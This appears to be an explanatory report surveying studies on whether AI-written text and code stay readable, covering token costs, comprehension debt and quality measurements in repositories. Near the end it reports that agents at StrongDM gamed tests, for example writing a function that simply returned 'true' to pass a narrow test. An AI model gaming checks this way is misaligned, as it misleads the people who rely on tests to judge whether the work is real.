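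The habit of leaving out "that" spread to similar phrases absent from the models' training, such as "sure (that)", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the restraint. Leaving out "that" rarely makes a sentence unintelligible, so the experiment shows the direction of the pressure but not the damage it does. The argument doesn't depend on the length penalty either, because the OpenAI model's solutions became unreadable while getting longer.

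Clark and colleagues collected chats, coding sessions and essays from fourteen widely used models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted constructions that earlier psychological research had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as stacks of three or more nouns and long gaps between related words. They also translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which tends to replace unusual wording with ordinary wording. If a construction became rarer after the round trip, plainer wording with roughly the same meaning had been available.

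Most of the frontier models used several of these constructions more often than the translated versions did. All nine used more rare word pairs than students' essays on the same topics, and more verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites". The developers of the Olmo family publish models from several stages of training. In that family, the differences grew from the base model to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason. This fits the reward explanation, though the stages also differ in other ways.

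Despite the trend, a newer model can evidently be easier to read than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5.5 used the difficult constructions less than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap. The paper does not establish what Anthropic changed, and Clark and colleagues did not test how well people understood the texts. From the coding sessions, they analysed the messages to the repository's owner but not the code, though those messages may be all that an owner reads.

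If rewarding models for right answers makes them explain less well, the most accurate models should write the least helpful reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on about 84,000 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, from twelve openly available models solving mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The researchers gave two much weaker models progressively more of each trace and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The average success rate over these partial traces measures how much the working helps a less capable reader.

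Accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, and a simple rank correlation over the paper's overall table of twelve models is only about −0.17, so the evidence for a general conflict between the two is weak. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Shorter traces were not always more helpful either. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, and its traces helped the weaker models more than those of Gemma 3 12B, which averaged 686. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

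### The price of indentation

Code contains many characters whose only purpose is to help people see its structure. These characters add to the number of tokens a language model has to process. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025), Pan, Sun and colleagues removed every space, line break and indentation that the programming language's grammar did not require. They asked ten models to fill in a missing middle section of programs in Java, C++, C# and Python, and ran tests on the results.

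The stripped programs took 24.5 per cent fewer input tokens on average. The reduction was about 35 per cent in Java but only 6.5 per cent in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar. No model's success rate fell by more than 4.2 percentage points in any language, none of the falls was statistically significant, and some scores rose. The models mostly still wrote neatly formatted code, so output shrank very little. When asked for compact output, GPT-4o wrote 27 per cent fewer output tokens on average and stayed as accurate in three of the languages, but Gemini 1.5 deleted spaces that the grammar required, and its success rate in C++ dropped from 67 to 11 per cent.

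The table converts the 2025 percentages into money saved on a billion input tokens of code, at the September 2026 prices that Clark and colleagues list.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of a billion | Saving at 24.5% | Saving in Python at 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 | $220 | $54 | $14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.40 | $4,400 | $1,078 | $286 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $11.00 | $11,000 | $2,695 | $715 |

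*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites an average of around four million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software faults. At that rate, a billion tokens would cover about 250 tasks, so stripping the layout would save at most about $4 a task with Opus 5.5. The actual saving would be lower, because much of what an agent reads is not code and providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

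Programmers can get this saving and keep their code readable, because a formatter can restore the layout automatically. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the layout before a model reads the code and restores it in the result for the programmer, in about 76 milliseconds per sample. The stripped version is derived from readable code, like a compiler's output, so unreadable code has almost no advantage over the best readable alternative.

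Pan and colleagues left names and comments in place, which, unlike formatting, a formatter cannot restore. These hardest-to-restore features may also be useful to models. Trivedi and Schmitt describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code fell from 87 to 59 per cent when researchers replaced meaningful names with uninformative ones.

### Do models work better on readable code?

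If models work better on readable code, competition between firms that use them could favour legibility even when no person reads the result. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene computes from warning signs such as deep nesting, duplicated logic and functions with too many branches. Code with a higher score should be easier for people to understand, and CodeScene counts 9 and above as healthy. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the metric.

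The team asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions, half of them healthy. Refactoring means improving a program's structure without changing what it does, so the team counted a new version as broken if it failed any of the original tests. Five medium-sized models, with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, broke healthy programs 15 to 30 per cent less often than unhealthy ones. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code using the same model, on only 1,000 programs because of the cost.

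| System | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code | Relative risk on healthy code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

Neither Claude result is statistically significant, but the table doesn't show that strong models no longer benefit from readable code. Claude Code's estimated reduction in risk, 27 per cent, is about as large as that of the medium-sized models. The estimate is very uncertain because the agent broke only 45 programs, 19 healthy and 26 unhealthy. The team would have needed roughly 3,500 programs of each kind to detect a difference of that size reliably.

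Claude Code's low failure rate is also partly due to its tendency to make small edits, which are less likely to break anything. It often just renamed variables and tidied the layout, and in most cases the CodeHealth score did not change. Competition programs are unusual too, because their authors write them quickly and seldom maintain them.

*TRIAGE* (Madeyski, 2026) hypothesizes that medium models benefit from clean code and frontier models do not. It proposes sending work on healthy code to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap model costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p, the expensive one costs C, and a test catches every failure. Trying the cheap model first costs c + (1 − p)C on average, which is less than C whenever p > c/C. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much, using it first saves money as long as it succeeds on more than one task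 in twenty. Readable code could therefore keep some economic value even if the best models didn't need it, because it would let firms use cheaper ones. Madeyski proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

### Later tests with coding agents

Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, compared clean and messy versions of six repositories. For three, agents made a clean repository messy by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents tidied a messy one. Both versions had to behave the same way under test. The researchers then wrote 33 tasks that named no files, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself, and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ten times per task on each version, for 660 runs in all.

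The agent was no more likely to succeed on clean code, passing 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1 per cent on the messy ones. But on the clean versions it used about 7 per cent fewer input tokens and 8.5 per cent fewer output tokens, and returned to files it had already edited 34 per cent less often.

The effect varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. When a task spanned several modules, clean code cut input tokens by 11 per cent. When it centred on one complicated function, clean code did not help, because tidying had spread the logic over more places. In one repository, agents had replaced two enormous functions with short ones that called named helpers, and a later task took 35 per cent fewer input tokens because the agent could search for the helper it needed. In another, tidying had added helpers around the important logic without simplifying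 it, and the clean version took 8 per cent more tokens. Of the 27 tasks designed to reveal a difference, 16 took fewer input tokens with clean code and 11 took more.

The most recent study, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), examined 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had written in 246 public repositories. Four agents reviewed each change and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. The researchers registered their main prediction before any run was complete, and repeated the process with three models, including Claude Sonnet 5. For changes of the same size, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens. The difference between a typical unhealthy score of 2.8 and a typical healthy one of 9.7 was roughly 22 to 35 per cent fewer tokens.

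The agents took more turns to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments. However, the link disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for file length. They think that poor structure produces long files, which take more tokens to read. The data would also fit a simpler explanation, in which length increases token use and the other signs of poor structure hardly matter. Splitting a long file would then save tokens even if the pieces were no easier to understand. The study did not measure the quality of the reviews, and one of its authors, Borg, works for CodeScene.

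The later evidence suggests that messy code now affects the cost of running agents more than their success rate. It doesn't establish that the advantage of readable code fades as models improve. Success rates on Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks were above 90 per cent, which left little room for clean code to raise them, and harder tasks might reveal a difference. No published experiment of this kind compares weaker and stronger models on the same repositories across a wide range of difficulty. The newest Claude model in these tests, Sonnet 5, is also cheaper than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, which firms may prefer for difficult work.

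### Buyers and old code

When the researchers measured correctness, they had an answer key or automatic checks, so they could identify wrong output without understanding it. A customer who buys a program or a forecast usually has no complete key, and legibility gives them one way to find errors. Correctness scores don't capture that benefit, so the experiments measure the drawbacks of legibility more fully than its value.

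No one in these tests had to choose between products. Kim and Lee's translator removes the loss of accuracy, but a vendor will pay to run it only if customers notice and care. Conversely, a firm that could save 25 per cent of its input tokens by stripping layout may not bother if model fees are a small part of its costs. Measuring how buyers respond would take data on prices and sales, or an experiment in which firms compete for customers and bear the cost of failures.

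The SonarSource experiment also didn't test how repositories change over time, since every run began with the same repository and ended after one task. Four million input tokens at Sonnet 5's price of $3.30 per million cost $13.20, so a saving of 7 per cent is worth less than a dollar a task. A clean-up that cost $5,000 would need more than 5,000 tasks to pay for itself. But this assumes that the messy repository gets no worse. Trivedi and Schmitt describe another test, SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs to meet changing requirements on 36 problems. The code generally became wordier and less structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable code that people maintained. If longer files make review more expensive, the cost of leaving a repository messy would grow with each change.

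## Experiments with programmers who inherit AI-assisted code

Messy code may make AI agents use more tokens, but people still do most of the maintenance. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that human developers made the large majority of later changes to AI-generated files in 100 popular repositories. Those developers can struggle because the code is unreadable, meaning that even a competent person who studies it can't follow it. They can also struggle with clear code that is merely unread because the person who accepted it never looked at it closely, but an afternoon of reading solves that problem.

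Both contribute to comprehension debt, the gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to a 2025 blog post by Jason Gorman. Ahmad measures the gap against what the team needs to know to maintain and change the code. By that standard, a script the team will run once and delete creates almost no debt, even if nobody reads it.

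Experimenters can separate the two losses by choosing who reads the code. If strangers work on programs written with and without AI, a difference between the groups points to the code itself. If programmers return to programs they have just produced, the result also depends on how much they learned while producing them.

### Strangers extending the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment in which programmers worked on strangers' code. It had 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

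Among the programmers who worked on the code first, those who used AI had a median completion time 30.7 per cent shorter than the others. This comparison is observational, because the researchers gave AI only to people who already liked working with it. The AI group also contained more Java beginners, which, if anything, should have slowed it down.

The second phase was a randomized trial, and it found no significant difference on any of its four measures.

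| Measure in the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending code written without AI (35 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth of the result | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

The trial measures readability because the second-phase participants had never seen the code before, and it found no evidence that AI assistance made the code harder to read. In the example of the illustrative firm, the first author saved time and the next programmer had no detectable extra difficulty.

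The trial could still have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The team wanted 128 people in this phase but got 75, which gave it a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 per cent chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants also worked with interruptions, so the researchers had to replace many recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

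Dropouts could also hide a disadvantage of inheriting AI-assisted code. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a solution that passed the tests, and the results exclude anyone who failed because the inherited code was too hard to work with. It is somewhat reassuring that the 24 first-phase solutions nobody extended had almost the same average CodeHealth as the rest.

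The age of the data is a more serious limit, because Borg and colleagues collected them between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents spread. The AI users mostly worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, and the team saw no one hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person had steered nearly all of the inherited code, so the trial provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote without human guidance.

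There were early signs that heavier AI use might lead to much longer solutions. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about nine-tenths of them comments, tests and a styling library. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, but a maintainer would still have had far more to read.

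### Authors searching their own code for bugs

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied people returning to code they had just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then secretly planted bugs in all three methods, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

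| | Own code | Code written with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked places that held no bug | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A language model had written the unfamiliar code for two of the three tasks, so it was largely similar to the participants' own chatbot-assisted code. Yet they took about twice as long to find each bug in it, probably because they had never worked on it rather than because it was hard to read. One participant found the unfamiliar code easier to follow than their own chatbot-assisted code and took this as evidence that people write clearer code than machines, but a model had written both.

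The difference between the first two columns is harder to interpret. Participants remembered less of the code that the chatbot had helped to write. They credited memory for finding 34 per cent of the bugs they found in it, compared with 59 per cent in their own code. This suggests that they had not read the code closely, and ten people admitted checking the chatbot's work only superficially. But eight participants, mostly novices, blamed unfamiliar functions or needless complexity, which make code harder to read.

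The debt was small when measured in time. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per method and added 30 seconds to the search. Participants also missed about a third of a bug more per method, out of four. The saving would disappear if each extra missed bug later took up more than about 28 minutes. In practice a short method seldom has four bugs, so the break-even time per bug would usually be higher. However, the participants searched within the same session, when even the chatbot's code was fresh in their minds.

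*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested the memory of 55 students over a longer period. Immediately after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked without AI accurately recalled a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. At a later test, 41 per cent of the AI users could not recall any line, up from 24 per cent, while the figure for the others stayed at 4 per cent. This is direct evidence of unread code. But programmers rarely need to recite their code, and the results don't show how much the students would have struggled with it in front of them.

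### Programmers who used an agent

Programmers who use a chatbot still have to move its code into the program themselves. An agent edits the files directly, which removes even that contact with the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* compared the two by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to use either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students had to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, and did not know that their understanding would be tested afterward.

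The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code, a large effect by psychologists' conventions. They were worse at recognising which functions and snippets their programs contained, and at saying what a piece of code was for. The groups did not clearly differ when the researchers showed them a snippet and asked how changing it would affect the game. Perhaps the code was readable enough once the students looked at it, though the researchers suspect that these questions were too easy.

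All the students then had to extend their own games without an agent, by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. The agent users started from more complete programs but did not do clearly better, because their weaker understanding roughly offset that advantage. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

Careful review was associated with better understanding. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62 per cent for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. These groups had only seven and six members respectively, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on an earlier quiz about web programming. Even so, their average was below the chatbot group's.

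Most of this evidence points to unread code as a cause. The students understood shorter programs better, which suggests that readability also mattered. Neither result comes from someone inheriting an agent's code with no prior knowledge of it. A version of the *Echoes of AI* trial using code from current agents would fill that gap, but none of these experiments did that.

People can work on existing code without coming to understand it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants changed a program that others had written. With GitHub Copilot, they finished sooner and passed more tests than without it, but showed no detectable gain in comprehension. Those who understood the program best had repeatedly inspected and revised the code. A passing test is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted the change understands it.

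### Learning an unfamiliar library

Unread code does less damage if the people responsible for it can read it when they need to. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial from Anthropic's research programme, tested whether programmers acquire that ability while working with AI. The 52 participants all used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

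Anthropic gives the average scores as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a difference of 17 percentage points. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The scores differed most on debugging questions and least on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by encountering and resolving more errors.

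From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
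| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious or able programmers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway, so these averages do not establish that asking for explanations removes the harm. The same review describes a non-programming trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts, but they too had chosen to do so.

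The trial bears on how many competent readers of code a firm will have later. It did not measure how readable AI's code is, since everyone took the same quiz, and it did not test knowledge of a particular program. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the trial does not show whether the AI users would have caught up over months of work with Trio.

Such comparisons are also becoming harder to run. In the researchers' first pilot, 35 per cent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced the share only to about 25 per cent, and the team moved to a platform where it could record screens.

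### Comprehension debt in students' diaries

These experiments last an hour or two, but comprehension debt builds up over weeks and falls due when someone has to change the code. Ahmad followed it over an eight-week software project at Karlstad University in Sweden, where teams of four to six students built applications with features such as mood tracking and step counting. The material is 621 diaries by 207 students, who could use AI freely. Ahmad found four ways in which the debt grew:

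- **Black-box acceptance.** Students pasted in code without understanding why it worked. One found, when the code later needed changing, that even its simplest syntax was hard to follow.
- **Context mismatch.** A chatbot that couldn't see the project suggested code that didn't fit, or was needlessly complex, and students lacked the knowledge to adapt it.
- **Atrophy through dependence.** With an assistant always available, students spent less time reading documentation and tracing errors themselves.
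- **Skipped verification.** Students accepted wrong code because they didn't know enough to see the mistake, and it surfaced only when the program ran.

Some students used AI in ways that reduced the debt. They asked it to explain code, or they rewrote its suggestions until they understood them and only then added them to the project.

Most of these patterns concern code that students didn't read. Context mismatch is partly about readability, because some students complained that the suggestions were too complicated. The patterns also reinforce one another, since a student who doesn't read one suggestion knows less when checking the next.

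The diaries are good evidence that these things happen and of how they unfold, and students had little reason to flatter themselves because the diaries didn't count towards their grades. But the diaries can't establish how common each pattern is, and Ahmad gives no frequencies. The study also has no comparison group, which matters because students who work without AI also copy code they don't understand. The most serious limitation is that students can't report gaps in their understanding that they haven't noticed.

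The experiments offer some evidence on whether programmers notice when they understand code less well. In the bug-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding of a method one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20 per cent less time per bug. Yet 18 of the 33 who gave ratings saw no difference between their own code and the code they had written with the chatbot. The agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming* recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent for future work. Self-reports are therefore informative about comprehension debt, but people still take on the debt when they are aware of it.

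Counting how often a team uses AI would be a poor substitute for measuring how well its members understand the code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a heavy user who tests and explains the results may build up little debt, while a single opaque component can create a large debt if everything depends on it. Ahmad suggests measuring how long team members take to explain a piece of code and how hard they find it to modify. Asking for the explanation before and after an hour with the code would also show whether the code was merely unread or is unreadable, since the hour should help a great deal in the first case and very little in the second.

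## Measurements of AI-written code in working repositories

Engineers at some companies no longer have time to study each piece of code for an hour. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes.

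### What the company figures count

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft had earlier put AI's share of their new code at over 20 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Anthropic's share in the low single digits in February 2025 and at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, counting only code merged into the production codebase. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic's leaders already put the share above 90 per cent at that time if scripts and experiments were included. The later figure of 90 per cent may therefore reflect a broader count as well as further growth.

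The volume figures are even harder to compare. According to The Next Web, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One quarter later the company reported a multiple of more than 45. Output may really have jumped, but the first figure is for merged code by a typical engineer, while the second is an average of contributed code. A few engineers who each run dozens of agents can raise an average without changing the typical engineer's output.

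The amount of code can also grow faster than the amount of work done. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that output had grown about fourfold, compared with an eightfold increase in code. The two figures cover different groups, but if both are roughly right, each unit of useful work now takes about twice as much code.

### Seconds per line

Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and colleagues spent an hour a day reading them. The table shows the reading time per line at Anthropic's two multiples.

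| Volume of code | Lines per engineer per day | With one hour of reading | With eight hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 100 | 36 seconds | 4 min 48 s |
| 8 times | 800 | 4.5 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 0.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The main point does not depend on the assumed 100 lines. At 45 times the volume, a full-time reader could keep up the 2024 pace only if one engineer's daily code took less than 11 minutes to read that year.

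*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built in five months using Codex, the company's coding agent, without writing a line by hand. Its figures can be interpreted without assuming a baseline. The repository grew to about a million lines. If the three original engineers had only read code, eight hours a day for roughly 105 working days, they would have had about nine seconds per line. Seven engineers, the team's later size, would have had about 21 seconds. Agents also wrote code that they later replaced, so reading everything would have left even less time per line.

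*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, concludes that such volumes quickly exceed what people can oversee thoroughly, and recommends automated review. But the arithmetic shows only that much of this code must go unread, which would be true even if every line were perfectly clear.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

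To find out whether AI tools make code harder to read, researchers need to know how the same projects would have developed without them. Difference-in-differences is a way of estimating this. Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 100 to 150 after it adopts a tool, while a similar project without the tool goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is

(150 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 40

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the projects and any trend that affects both. It gives the right answer only if the adopter would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other project, which nobody can observe directly.

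He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They identified 806 GitHub projects that had added Cursor configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no Cursor configuration files but had the same main language and similar recent activity.

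Because the projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers used a version of the method with two steps. First, using only months without Cursor, they fitted a model of each outcome:

Ŷᵢₜ(0) = μᵢ + λₜ + Γ′Zᵢₜ

Here μᵢ is the usual level of the outcome in project i, λₜ represents whatever affected all projects in month t, and Zᵢₜ contains characteristics that change over time, such as the project's age and size. They then used the model to predict each adopter's outcomes in the months after adoption, and averaged the differences between the actual and predicted values. Before adoption, the two groups showed no detectable difference in the trend of any outcome.

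| Outcome | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | +2.6%, not significant | Up 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then no gain |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Three to five times the usual number in the first month, no gain after the second |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | Persisted over the following six months |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Persisted over the following six months |
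| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant | No clear effect |

Static-analysis tools inspect code without running it and flag likely problems. The complexity score is meant to reflect how hard code is to understand, and it penalises nesting. Three "if" statements in a row score three points, but three placed inside one another score six.

He and colleagues attribute much of the lasting increase to the growth of the codebases, since more code brings more warnings and more branches. In their second model, which tracks size, speed and quality from month to month, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 per cent. The model also accounts for the previous month's complexity, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent in the table. The 9 per cent increase is the best evidence in these records that AI-assisted code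 is harder to read as well as more plentiful.

Complexity also slowed later work. By the model's coefficient, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by

1 − 2^(−0.718) ≈ 39 per cent

The paper's text gives 64.5 per cent, which is the increase in lines added that the same coefficient implies when complexity halves. A 42 per cent rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22 per cent, far too little to cancel the boost from Cursor in the same model. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried the tool eagerly, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, the gain in speed continued.

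Projects that lost the gain had only two months of extra speed and were left with a more complex codebase. But the median adopter had just three contributors, and most had adopted Cursor by early 2025. Many projects in both groups also used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with work done entirely by hand.

### Faults that AI commits add, fix and leave behind

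A configuration file shows when a project adopted a tool but not which lines the tool wrote. Liu and colleagues examined individual commits, counting one as AI-written if its record gave an agent's account, name or e-mail address as the author, or listed an AI tool as co-author. This method misses AI-written code that people commit under their own names alone. The researchers found about 302,600 AI-written commits by five assistants, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, in 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Of 100 commits they checked manually, 99 were labelled correctly and one was no longer available.

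The researchers ran static-analysis tools on each affected file before and after the commit. They attributed a problem to the commit only if the warning was new and pointed to a line the commit had changed. By this test, AI commits introduced 484,366 problems. About 89 per cent were code smells, which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily stop it from working. Another 6 per cent were errors in the code's logic or references, and 5 per cent were security weaknesses. 9.1 per cent of commits introduced at least one problem, and those that did averaged more than 17 each.

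Many of the smells have little to do with legibility. The most common was broad exception handling, which catches every kind of error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, Claude Code wrote a passage that ignores any failure to load a file. The passage is easy to follow but leaves no record of what went wrong, so it harms auditability more than legibility. Unused variables and reused names are more relevant to legibility, since they can mislead a reader.

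AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced. But they introduced more logic errors and security weaknesses than they fixed. For example, the agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 per cent were still present in the latest version of the code. Dividing their totals by the number of commits shows that the rate of new problems varied with the commit's age.

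| Age of the AI commits | Number of commits | Problems introduced per commit | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 1.64 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.39 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.57 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 1.22 | 22.8% |

Older problems in the table are no less likely to remain than newer ones. This suggests that many problems either disappear early or stay for a long time, since teams fixing them at a steady rate would have left fewer of the older ones. However, a problem also counts as gone if someone deletes the file or rewrites it for another reason.

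The study has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues considered one unreliable because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so some commits labeled as human would contain AI-written code. The survival rate therefore doesn't show whether AI-written code ages worse than human-written code. The tools also raise false alarms, which made up about one in seven of the problems that the researchers checked by hand.

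### Duplicated code

GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code changes, has warned since 2024 that AI assistants lower code quality. Its dataset of 623 million changes is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for any trend, but it can't separate the effect of AI from changes over the same years in who writes code and what they build. GitClear also has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they need to measure code quality. A study by He and colleagues, which had a comparison group, found no significant rise in duplication across all adopters, though there may have been a modest one among the heaviest users of Cursor.

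Even a well-measured rise in duplication would be weak evidence about how easy code is to read. If a program checks dates with the same ten lines in five places, each copy is as easy to follow as a single shared version, and may be easier because the reader doesn't have to look elsewhere. The danger is that someone corrects four copies and overlooks the fifth. Removing duplication can also make code harder to follow if it scatters the logic, as tidying did in some of Trivedi and Schmitt's repositories.

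### Teams that have stopped reading

Some teams now have a policy of not reading their code. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, set up an AI team in July 2025. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

The team first relied on ordinary tests. The agents found shortcuts, such as a function that simply returned "true" and so passed a narrow test. The team then wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures success as

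satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

Agents built imitations of the outside services the product depends on, including Slack and Google Docs, so that they could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The scenarios check the product's behaviour without requiring anyone to understand its code. Their main weakness is that they cover only situations someone thought to include. The model that acts as judge can also be wrong.

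*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), by a programmer who visited the team of three, describes two of its public repositories. One contains no code, only three documents that specify a program in detail for other people's agents to build. The other contains about 32,000 lines of conventional code, which people can still read. Willison questions the cost of the team's approach. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month, which in many places would pay for another engineer to read code.

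The product manages users' permissions, so a fault could affect people who had no part in the decision not to review its code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this way of working disrupts how responsibility for software is usually assigned, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

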